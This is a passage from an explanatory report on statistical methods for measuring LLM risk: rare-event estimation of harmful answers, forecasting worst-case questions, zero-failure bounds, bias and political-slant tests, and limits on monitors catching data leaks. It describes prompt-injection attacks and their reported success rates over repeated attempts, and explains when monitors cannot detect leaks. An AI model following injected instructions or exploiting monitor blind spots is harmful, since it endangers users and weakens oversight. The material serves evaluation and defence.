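An unbiased estimate is correct on average over all possible runs, but a tester normally does only one run, and almost every run can give a wrong estimate. Suppose the assistant has a third harmful answer, such as a forged text message from the bank, which the original produces with probability 0.0001 and the less safe version with probability 0.00001. The original's true rate of harmful answers is now 2 in 10,000. About 99 percent of the time, 1,000 samples from the less safe version will not include the forged message, and the estimate will be close to 1 in 10,000, half the true rate. In the remaining 1 percent, the message will appear with a weight of 10 and raise the estimate to about 1 in 100, which is 50 times the true rate.

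Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage and point out that a finite batch of samples may not reveal it, since the weights can look steady when the answers with enormous weights haven't come up. Their method trains the altered model to make the rare event common while penalising it for relying on a few easy ways of producing it. They tested this on two small models with more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish separately, some as rare as one in a billion. For the simplest kind of event, with probabilities below one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. On the smaller model, GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error for such events averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16, which is still small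 enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, reran the method of Angell and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B and found it less accurate than the original tests suggest. They compared it with brute force on three categories of harmful request, using 1,024 samples. Its average estimates were off by 31 percent for disinformation, 44 percent for hate and harassment, and 129 percent for illegal goods. For illegal goods, the brute-force rate was 0.25 percent and the estimate was 0.57 percent. Fewer than 1 in 200 of the method's samples in that category were harmful, so it had very few answers to reweight. Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and even the largest error still leaves the order of magnitude right.

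Their alternative samples only from the original model. It pauses partway through a batch of answers, copies those that seem to be heading towards harm, drops some of the rest, and adjusts the weights to keep the total probability the same. Its errors in the same three categories were between 14 and 26 percent. The samples also remain useful if the bank later broadens its definition of harm, because nobody tuned the sampling model to the old definition.

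All three methods require access to the model's internals or to the probabilities it assigns to tokens. A developer has both, but an outside tester of a closed commercial model usually has neither and must rely on repeated sampling. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which presents another approach, describes the field as "still in its infancy". Angell and colleagues tested only single questions and models that don't reason before they answer, but they explain how to extend the formula to longer exchanges with a simulated user.

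### Forecasting the risk from questions nobody has tested

An accurate rate for one question may be a poor guide to the rate for the same question in other words. Angell and colleagues used another model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. The rewording often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28 percent with the worst rewording. Ordinary sampling on 100 of the questions confirmed the pattern. In 100 samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11 percent of the original questions and to 61 percent of the worst rewordings.

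A developer therefore has to estimate the risk over a whole population of questions, most of which nobody has tested. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, had worked on this problem a year earlier. They distinguish several measures of risk, including these two:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among *n* questions. It shows how dependable the best attack will be.
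- **Aggregate risk** is the probability of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of the *n* questions once. If their elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, it equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Worst-query risk can be much lower than aggregate risk. If 100,000 questions each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the worst-query risk is 0.001 percent, but the aggregate risk is about 63 percent, which is the chance of getting at least one harmful answer when each question is asked once.

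To forecast either measure, Jones and colleagues need to know how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of questions increases. They first turn each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

Jones and colleagues then use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the highest flood in a century. The maxima of many different distributions approach one of three standard forms, and the researchers assume that their scores follow the one called the Gumbel distribution. In that case, the score that only 1 in *n* questions exceeds rises almost linearly with the logarithm of *n* for large *n*. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger *n*.

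Suppose a bank tests 1,000 questions. The top 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 1 in 1,000 have one of at least 10⁻⁴. If the scores fall on a straight line, every tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, then to about −2.7 for 10,000 questions and −1.8 for 100,000. The bank should therefore expect the worst of 100,000 questions to produce a harmful answer about 1.7 percent of the time, even though the worst question in its test did so in about one of every 10,000 answers.

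Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on questions about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological topics, with 100,000 machine-written questions for each. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their combinations of test size, deployment size and model, 72 percent were that close. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ten. Having fewer low forecasts is an important advantage in a safety test, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

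Most of these results use the probability of one fixed harmful sentence as a proxy for harm. Jones and colleagues usually calculated this because sampling thousands of answers to every question would have taken too much computation. It underestimates the true risk, since a model can word the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled complete answers and checked them for a keyword, and the forecasts were typically accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. They suggested importance sampling as a way to get real elicitation probabilities with less computation, and Angell and colleagues later provided such a method.

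The forecasts depend on test questions and deployment questions coming from the same distribution. A developer can approximate this by testing on questions from past use or a small trial release. But people who want harmful answers change their wording when an attempt fails, and new kinds of fraud appear after the test is over, so the line no longer describes the questions people ask. Angell and colleagues used 30 percent of their 7,725 reworded questions to predict the worst cases among the other 70 percent. The predictions were good, but they had split the questions at random, which avoids this problem by making the two groups alike and can put rewordings of one question in both.

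### What a test with no failures rules out

Tests often end without a failure, and this result puts an upper limit on the plausible failure rate. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95 percent confidence is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 percent, which is about 3/n unless *n* is very small.

| Trials with no failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Expected failures per million queries at that rate |
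|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 950,000 |
| 129 | 2.3% | 23,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

After 3,000 trials with no failure, a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000 is still plausible, and at that rate a million queries would produce about 1,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. A single refusal rules out almost no possible failure rates. Liu and colleagues cite a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. If each message had a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, ChatGPT would produce about 2,500 such replies a day. Nearly all of those messages are harmless, so the real number would depend on how many carry such a risk.

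The bound's scope depends on how the tester chose the trials. If the bank samples 3,000 answers to one question, the bound applies only to that question. If it samples one answer to each of 3,000 randomly chosen customer questions, the bound applies to the average rate across customers' questions, and the test could easily miss a rare wording that nearly always produces a harmful answer. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers, the highest plausible rate after a clean test doubles. A safety certificate based on such a test would have to state the sampling method and the judge's miss rate along with the bound.

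The second row of the table matches a real result. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no prompt injection attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the model will face, a success rate of up to 2.3 percent would still be plausible. But they were test scenarios, and real attackers can look for others. The same article reports a success rate of 2.0 percent after 15 attempts in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5 percent for the previous model, Opus 4.8.

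### Counting attempts in red-teaming

A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of safety if the red team tried it only once. A useful report gives the number of attempts on each question, the number that succeeded, and the sampling settings. VentureBeat describes such figures from Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a prompt injection succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on a single attempt without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, it succeeded at least once 78.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

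The first two of those figures also show why a developer can't simply extrapolate from a single-attempt rate. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance, at least one of 200 would be practically certain to succeed. The reported figure for 200 attempts is lower, which suggests that attacks differ greatly, with some working quickly and about a fifth failing every time. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for such differences by estimating how the chance of success varies from question to question. From 100 attempts per question, they predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also compared two methods of attack on GPT-4.1-mini and found that the one less successful on a single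 attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

A report must also define success over several attempts. *The Great Pretender* (2026) distinguishes between counting a question as broken if at least one attempt succeeds and counting it only if all of them do. More attempts raise the at-least-one measure and lower the all-attempts measure. The bank should use the at-least-one measure, because a fraudster needs only one successful attempt to get a passcode script. The all-attempts measure is more relevant to someone who wants to sell a dependable jailbreak.

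Some published failure rates are per attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks generated by OpenAI's automated red-teaming model in August 2026, and cautions that this is not the probability of a breach in actual use. If each try independently had that chance of success, an attacker would have about a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. In a conversation, the tries may not be independent, because each turn can change the odds for the next.

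Red teams also have to divide their budget between repeating a question and trying new wordings. Angell and colleagues suggest that when finding new wordings is expensive, repeated sampling could expose failures with fewer wordings. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between generating more attacks with a cheaper model and fewer with a better one. The forecasts were right about the better option 63 percent of the time, and 79 percent of the time when the options differed by more than a factor of 100.

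The same arithmetic applies after a developer retrains a model to remove a failure. Suppose the red team found a question that produced the passcode script once in 1,000 answers. If the retraining had no effect, the model would still refuse on a single retest 99.9 percent of the time. The developer needs about 3,000 new answers without a failure to say with 95 percent confidence that the rate has fallen below 1 in 1,000.

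## Political slant and unequal treatment of users

Counting failures works only when a judge can recognise each one. Suppose the bank's assistant advises one customer with spare money to open a savings account and another in the same position to buy into an investment fund. Both answers are sound, but if the assistant mostly recommends savings accounts to women and funds to men, the bank is treating them unequally. A chatbot can have a political slant in the same way, by writing a strong essay for one party and a merely adequate one for the other.

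Researchers look for such patterns by changing one detail of a prompt and comparing the answers. Some tests change only a person's name, while others make the same kind of request from opposite political sides.

### Changing only the name

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (OpenAI, 2024) compared ChatGPT's answers to the same request from users with different names. GPT-4o judged whether the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. The study used about 1.1 million prompts across 66 kinds of task. First-person fairness means fairness toward the person using the chatbot, whereas most earlier research looked at decisions about other people, such as résumé screening.

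A raw count of stereotyped pairs would be misleading, because answers vary anyway. Suppose the bank's assistant ignores names and recommends savings half the time and funds half the time. In a quarter of all pairs, the woman will hear about savings and the man about funds, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter it will be the other way round. The study therefore subtracts one from the other:

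net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that fit its reverse

Here the net rate is zero. If the assistant instead recommends savings to 60 percent of women and 40 percent of men, 36 percent of pairs fit the stereotype and 16 percent fit its reverse. The net rate is then 20 percent, which equals the gap between the two groups' rates.

According to *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI's summary of the study, answers were equally good whatever gender or ethnicity the user's name suggested. Harmful stereotypes appeared in about 0.1 percent of cases overall, and in up to about 1 percent in some domains on older models. The task "Write a story" produced the most. Users with female-sounding names also got stories with female protagonists more often. Some users might like this and others might not, and nobody could notice the pattern from one story. GPT-4o's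 ratings matched those of human raters more than 90 percent of the time on gender but less often on race, so the figures on race are weaker evidence.

OpenAI still runs a version of this test. The *GPT-5.6 system card* describes more than 600 difficult prompts, each answered for a user with a typically male or female name. OpenAI chose them because GPT-4o-mini had shown a lot of bias on them, and it divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in ordinary use. The test could therefore miss bias that a newer model shows on prompts GPT-4o-mini handled well. The right divisor may also differ between models.

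The most careful recent name test, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), concerns applicants instead of users. It sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The test used 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, with 40 names per profile chosen to signal race and gender. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates.

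None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Without correction, 36 independent tests at the usual 5 percent level would produce at least one false alarm about 84 percent of the time. In hiring, the models rated applications with Black names 0.047 points higher than those with White names, about half the advantage reported in an earlier study of charitable aid. The hiring difference would have been significant if it had been the only one tested.

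How much a result like this shows depends on how well the test can detect a gap. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding artificial gaps to the triage rankings. They measured an added gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish added gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. For hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty of the size reported in the aid study, but they couldn't for lending or triage. Being listed first moved a candidate up 0.11 positions, which was at least comparable to any demographic effect they measured.

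The models also recognised obvious tests. When the four candidates had identical profiles and differed only in the race their names suggested, the models always ranked them equal. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby, so the ties are weak evidence about how the models treat race. When asked what such a request was for, they answered 89 percent of the time that it was a fairness test. To get informative rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran also varied the quality of the profiles and balanced the names across many requests.

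Names are also only one clue to a person's background. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group led to different conclusions about the size and even the direction of bias. A bank whose assistant passes a bias test based on names therefore can't assume that the assistant treats customers equally when their dialect reveals their background.

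### One pair, an average and a lack of variety

People often run together three findings that require different evidence.

| Finding | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Changing the name changes the answers to one particular request | Many answers to that request under each name |
| One group gets a certain answer more often on average | Many answers for each group, across a representative set of requests |
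| The answers lack variety, whoever asks | Many answers to open-ended requests, and a standard for how varied they should be |

A single pair of differing answers is weak evidence that a name affected the assistant's decision. If the assistant approves a given application half the time, two independent answers to it will differ half the time even if the name has no effect. The tester therefore has to submit the application repeatedly under each name. About 20 answers per name would usually be enough to detect a large effect, such as approval rates of 90 and 50 percent. Swapping names within a demographic group also helps. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of models that assess emergency patients, changes Keisha to Aaliyah as well as changing patients' gender. If both swaps alter the answers equally often, gender is a poor explanation for the changes.

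Small differences in average rates require far more answers. Suppose the true approval rates are 50 and 52 percent. The bank wants a test that raises a false alarm only 5 percent of the time when there is no gap (the significance level) and detects this gap 80 percent of the time (the power). For independent answers, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

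where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power. With these rates, n = 7.84 × 0.4996 / 0.0004, or about 9,800. The bank needs roughly 10,000 answers per group, and it would still miss the gap one time in five.

| True rates | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | About 400 |
| 50% and 55% | About 1,600 |
| 50% and 52% | About 9,800 |
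| 50% and 51% | About 39,000 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | About 23,500 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. The last row is close to the stereotype rates in OpenAI's study, which is why a study of that kind has to be so large.

Matching can reduce the sample size needed. If the bank submits each application under both names and the decisions differ in only 10 percent of pairs, with 6 percent favoring one name and 4 percent the other, about 2,000 pairs are enough to detect the same two-point gap. Vohra and Ravikiran benefited from matching when they estimated the gap in hiring decisions between Black and White names at −0.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.5 to +0.2. But they also used the least random setting, so their models' answers varied less than a chatbot's normally do.

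An average gap among real customers doesn't show that the name caused it, because the groups may ask for different things. Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made this mistake. When they reworded the instructions, the raw scores seemed to shift against Black names by 0.32 points. But the smaller sample had paired Black and White names with different applications, and on shared applications the rewording had an effect of only 0.01 points. An average gap of zero can also mislead, because an assistant that favours men on mortgages and women on car loans may show no overall gap.

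Both kinds of comparison can miss a lack of variety. If the assistant recommends a savings account to everyone, changing the user's name doesn't change the answer, and the recommendation rate is the same for every group. Cohere gives the example of a system that never writes a story about an LGBTQ couple, whatever the prompt, a fault known as erasure. A tester can look for erasure by sampling many stories and counting those that feature such couples. If 5 percent of stories should feature them, a run of 60 stories without one would happen by chance less than 5 percent of the time. The calculation is easy, but someone has to justify the expected share of 5 percent.

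### Asking for the same help from both sides

Political tests have to compare requests that differ in more than a name. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics in US politics. One pair covers healthcare policy from a Democratic and a Republican perspective. The tasks include persuasive essays, funny stories and summaries of the research behind a position.

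A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read both answers and decided whether one was better or both were similarly helpful. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* counts a pair as even-handed if the grader gives the "similarly helpful" verdict a probability of about one half or more. The test also grades each answer separately for refusal and for acknowledgement of opposing views.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97 percent of pairs, Grok 4 on 96, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94, GPT-5 on 89 and Llama 4 Maverick on 66. The ranking deserves some caution because Claude ran with its usual system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), which included an instruction to be even-handed. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt, and Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference.

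Changing the grader changed few verdicts. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92 percent of the even-handedness verdicts, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 percent of the time. But most pairs were even-handed, so two graders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was a moderate 0.55. The graders differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer merely said that the issue was complicated, while Claude required comparable substance on both sides.

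The headline score doesn't show which side got the better answers. A score of 95 percent on 1,350 pairs leaves about 68 uneven ones. If these split evenly between left and right, the model is somewhat erratic but has no overall slant, whereas if all 68 favoured the same side, it is slanted. Even a split of 43 to 25 would be fairly good evidence of a slant, because a split at least that lopsided would occur only about 4 percent of the time if the model favoured neither side. A report on slant should therefore give the number of uneven pairs that favoured each side.

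OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published a month earlier, uses about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 Thinking scores each answer separately from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. It checks whether the answer dismisses the user's view, amplifies the user's slant, presents political opinions as the model's own, covers only one side, or refuses without good reason.

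The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than the older GPT-4o and o3. Bias was slight on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and moderate on charged ones, and strongly charged liberal prompts made the models less objective than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI's grader judged one answer at a time, so OpenAI could see that asymmetry only by comparing average scores across groups of prompts. This comparison still misses any bias that the grader doesn't catch in individual answers. For example, if every answer covers both sides but the conservative arguments are always a little weaker, a grader may pass them all.

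OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If 1 percent of responses were political, up to 1 percent of those could be biased without exceeding the estimate. At the 2.5 billion messages a day mentioned earlier, 0.01 percent would be 250,000 responses a day.

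### What the right pattern would be

A test can show that answers differ without showing that they should be the same. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) sees an urgent need for a clear and consistent definition. Existing tests combine at least three standards that can conflict.

Under equal treatment, the model gives everyone answers of similar length and tone, with the same number of caveats. This standard is easy to measure and often right when only the user's name differs, since a customer's name has no bearing on which account suits her. It works less well for politics, where two good essays may need different structures. Anthropic's grader mostly applies a standard of equal quality, which allows answers to differ as long as they are similarly helpful.

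The hardest cases are those where the evidence favours one side. Anthropic's prompts include requests for research supporting a position, and it tells the grader to consider reputable statistics and expert testimony when judging arguments. If one position has thirty solid studies behind it and the other has two, an accurate model will produce unequal answers. The model could make the answers look equal by padding the weaker case or leaving out most of the stronger one, but either would mislead the reader. Anthropic also wants Claude to be accurate and comprehensive on any topic, so its aims can conflict with the score. The case for equal quality is much stronger for persuasive essays, because the user has knowingly asked for advocacy.

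Following the evidence isn't a complete answer either, because many political disagreements are about values. In an article from Stanford's business school, the researcher Andy Hall suggests that users may see a model that just states facts as biased. He also warns that a neutral tone could reinforce the status quo, which is itself a slant. In *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one writer asks whether a perfectly central score on a political questionnaire would show neutrality or just a bias towards centrism. Another replies that making models agree or disagree with short statements brings out their latent tendencies, whereas their answers in real conversations depend on how well they compensate for those tendencies.

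*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can prescribe fair outcomes for a system with so many uses, but that providers and the businesses deploying their models can follow specified processes. For the bank, that could mean publishing which answers should be equal across groups, which may differ and why before it runs the test, so that it can't later pick whichever standard makes the results look best.

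### Fixed test sets and live answers

Written principles don't settle the dispute, because someone still has to apply them. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites research by Buyl and colleagues on the data developers use to train models on human preferences. In a large share of cases, the stated principles conflicted or didn't favour either answer, so the person or model choosing between the answers had to use discretion. A deployed model also has to use discretion. Given a vague request, it can ask a question, answer tentatively, refuse or offer something narrower. Razeghi argues that a model interprets its principles through these choices, and that many of these choices appear only in the distribution of answers it gives in deployment.

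Many tests can't measure that distribution because they use a fixed corpus of existing answers, which the model or a grader only evaluates. Suppose the bank's assistant gets a vague question about borrowing. In live use it recommends a loan 60 percent of the time, asks a question 30 percent and refuses 10 percent. In the bank's test corpus, 25 percent of the answers recommend a loan, 50 percent ask a question and 25 percent refuse. If the fault is recommending a loan without asking a question first, the corpus gives a failure rate of 25 percent, while the rate in live use is 60 percent.

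Razeghi proves a limit on this error for any measure of harm between 0 and L:

|live risk − corpus risk| ≤ 2L × TV

TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. In the example it is ½ × (0.35 + 0.20 + 0.15) = 0.35. With L = 1, the formula limits the error to at most 0.70, twice the actual error of 0.35, and guarantees that the error is zero when the two distributions match.

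The name tests and political tests avoid this problem because the models write their own answers. The tests still use chosen prompts, though, while Razeghi's formula assumes that the test and live use have the same prompts. OpenAI's sample of real traffic addresses that mismatch, and its *GPT-5.5 system card* describes a similar approach to prohibited content, using prompts that resemble real traffic. But real traffic rarely contains matched pairs. A bank that wants both realistic requests and a clean comparison could sample real requests, remove identifying details and submit each under several names, much as OpenAI did in 2024.

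### Training when every answer passes

Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed partly by rewarding answers that fit certain character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. The aim is sensible, but the reward, like OpenAI's safe-completion reward, scores each answer separately from the model's other answers.

Suppose a grader scores recommendations of savings and of funds equally, at 0.8, because both are sound. If the assistant recommends savings with probability p and funds otherwise, its average reward is 0.8p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8, whatever p is. It can recommend savings to 70 percent of women and 30 percent of men without losing any reward, so this reward does not train it to close the gap.

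Such training can still help when the answers that make up the pattern get lower scores. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* found that reinforcement learning reduced measured bias by a factor of 3 to 12.

A developer could instead score two matched answers together, taking their average and subtracting a penalty for the gap:

reward = (a + b)/2 − λ|a − b|

Here a and b are the scores of the two answers, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the essay for a left-wing request scores 0.9 and the essay for the matching right-wing request scores 0.6. With λ = 1, the reward is 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45. Improving the weaker essay to 0.9 would raise the reward to 0.9, but making the better one worse until both score 0.6 would also raise it, to 0.6. Keeping λ below one half removes the incentive to make the better essay worse. Even then, the formula doesn't correct the difference in the savings and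 funds example, because both answers score 0.8 and the gap is zero. To correct that pattern, the developer has to count how often each group gets each kind of advice and include the difference in those rates in the reward.

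## A data leak that one transcript cannot reveal

Bias tests need many answers because the fault is a difference in rates. A privacy breach can happen in a single answer and be just as hard to recognise from that answer alone. Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant which phone number it has on file for her, and it gives a number ending in 4471. The answer is correct if the number is hers and a leak of personal data if it belongs to another customer whose data the system was handling at the same moment, but the transcript is the same either way.

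Ordinary software faults can cause such leaks. Servers that run language models often store the results of processing a text and reuse them when a new request begins the same way. In a September 2026 paper that measures how well monitors catch leaks between customers, Xu reproduced a real fault in this kind of server software. The software labelled each stored text with a short code, but two different texts could get the same code. Xu crafted a request whose code matched another customer's, and the faulty version returned that customer's data every time.

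### The same words in both cases

Xu's main experiment uses short simulated sessions. In each, a user asks for a personal detail and the assistant states a value. A language model monitor then reads the exchange and approves or blocks it. There are 40 kinds of detail, each with four equally plausible values.

For each session, a program draws two values from the pool and randomly assigns one to the user and the other to another customer. In a clean session the assistant states the user's own value, and in a leaking session it states the other customer's. If the two values end in 4471 and 9082, each is equally likely to be the user's, so 4471 appears equally often in clean and leaking sessions. No monitor, however sophisticated, can therefore use the stated value to tell which kind of session it is reading.

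Real leaks are often easier to spot because the leaked value is of the wrong kind, as when the assistant answers a question about a delivery address with a blood group. Xu therefore made a graded series in which a chosen share of the leaks have this kind of mismatch.

### The limit on any single-transcript monitor

The limit uses two measures. **Balanced accuracy** averages the percentage of leaking transcripts that the monitor blocks and the percentage of clean transcripts that it approves. A monitor that approves everything scores (0 + 100)/2 = 50 percent, and so does one that blocks everything, so 50 percent is no better than chance.

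**Total variation distance** (TV), used earlier to compare test answers with live ones, here measures how far leaking transcripts differ from clean ones. A leaking session and a clean session each have some probability of producing a transcript from a given set. TV is the largest difference between those two probabilities across all possible sets. It is 0 when both kinds of session produce the same transcripts equally often, and 1 when they have no transcript in common.

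The limit follows in a few steps:

1. A monitor that reads one transcript at a time divides all possible transcripts into those it blocks and those it approves. Call the blocked set B.
2. Let L(B) be the probability that a leaking session produces a transcript in B, and C(B) the probability that a clean session does.
3. The monitor blocks a share L(B) of leaks and approves a share 1 − C(B) of clean sessions, so its balanced accuracy is ½[L(B) + 1 − C(B)].
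4. That equals ½ + ½[L(B) − C(B)].
5. By the definition of TV, L(B) − C(B) can't exceed TV.

So for every such monitor,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV

A monitor reaches the limit if it blocks exactly the transcripts that leaking sessions produce more often than clean sessions do. A monitor that decides partly at random can't do better, because its score is only an average of the scores of fixed monitors.

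| TV | Leaks in the experiment | Best possible monitor | Highest balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The value is always of the right kind | Cannot do better than chance | 50% |
| 0.2 | One leak in five shows a value of the wrong kind | Blocks that fifth and approves every clean session | (20 + 100)/2 = 60% |
| 1 | Every leak shows a value of the wrong kind | Blocks every leak and approves every clean session | 100% |

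The best possible monitor may need knowledge that no real monitor has. In a control experiment, the leaks always showed one particular value from the correct pool. TV was again 1, but only someone who knew how the program chose its values could have used the pattern. The models averaged 49.8 percent.

A longer transcript doesn't raise the limit if the extra text is the same in both cases. Xu built agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns around the same question, and the average score with one transcript stayed between 49.6 and 50.3 percent.

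### What nine models did

Xu tested nine language models as monitors. When TV was 0, all of them scored about 50 percent, the highest score possible. When TV was 1, they averaged only 60.9 percent, and the best reached 70 percent. A 20-line program scored 100 percent in that case by checking whether the value belonged to the pool for the requested detail.

Most of that shortfall arose because the models had not been told what to check. When Xu added an instruction to ask whether the value was of the right kind, the average for the seven models in this comparison rose from 58.9 to 83.8 percent, which closed 61 percent of the gap to a perfect score. With TV at 0, the same instruction left them at chance, as it had to. The remaining 16 points have no explanation yet.

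When TV is 0, the monitor needs more information. One source is **replay**, which means running the same request again with different data in the other customer's place. If the phone number changes, the answer depended on someone else's data. Xu varied both the information and the instructions:

| What the monitor had | Balanced accuracy without a comparison rule | Balanced accuracy with a comparison rule |
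|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4%, imagining a second run |
| The transcript and an actual second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The transcript and the user's true value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

The rule was to block the session if the two values differed. Imagining a second run was useless because the models could not know what a real one would show. They usually repeated the value they had already seen and approved the session. When they did invent a different value, they mostly ignored the rule and approved the session anyway. The imagined value matched the real one 1.2 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for blind guessing among four values.

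The models also chose "cannot verify" only 12.6 percent of the time when Xu offered that option on cases that nobody could have decided. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98 percent of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81 percent of the clean sessions.

The last row of the table gives a simpler remedy for the phone number. The bank has the customer's record, so an ordinary program can check the number against it before the bank sends the reply. Replay is more useful when nobody has recorded the right answer, as with the transfer that takes three days for a customer with a police flag and one day for everyone else. Security software can also label secret data and track the labels through a system, but Pandey and colleagues point out that this fails when the secret only influences a decision, because no labelled value reaches the output.

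In an earlier version of the benchmark, Xu wrote the pairs of values by hand, and in 25 of the 28 pairs whose values had an order, the other customer's value was the larger, higher-tier or later one. A monitor could therefore beat chance by blocking large numbers, even though two leading language models had certified all 40 pairs as impossible to judge from one transcript. The coin toss removed this cue, and three of Xu's findings did not hold after the correction. One was that models given the user's true value reach 90 percent without a comparison rule. After the correction, they reached 68.2 percent.

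The models, which include GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Sonnet 4, are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones may well detect a blood group in an address field without a hint. Nine models are also too few to show whether more capable ones do better. The limit doesn't depend on the model, so a newer monitor would still score 50 percent when TV is 0.

### The cost of a second run

The idea of running a system twice to catch leaks is older than language models. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) describes secure multi-execution, in which one copy of a program receives the real secrets and another receives default values. In one version, a monitor compares the public outputs of the two copies, and a difference reveals a leak.

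A language model's wording varies, so a monitor that blocks every session in which the two replies differ will block nearly everything. Xu therefore told the monitor to compare only the stated value. Two runs can still show the same value by coincidence, which happens one time in four with a pool of four values. More runs make this less likely, and balanced accuracy rose from 88.4 percent with two runs to 99.3 percent with four and 99.8 percent with eight.

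Replay takes far more runs when a secret only changes the odds of an answer, for example if the police flag makes the assistant slightly more likely to quote a three-day wait. The bank then has to compare rates, as it does for loan approvals, and the number of runs grows in the same way. Xu proves that reliably detecting a difference of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² runs with the flag and as many without it. For a difference of one percentage point (ε = 0.01), that is on the order of 10,000 runs for each condition. A bank could do this many runs before it releases an assistant, but hardly for every customer's question.

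The bank also has to decide which parts of the replies to compare. Xu added a detail that the assistant mentions in passing and that can leak too:

| What the monitor compared | Leaks caught in the requested detail | Leaks caught in the passing detail | Clean sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
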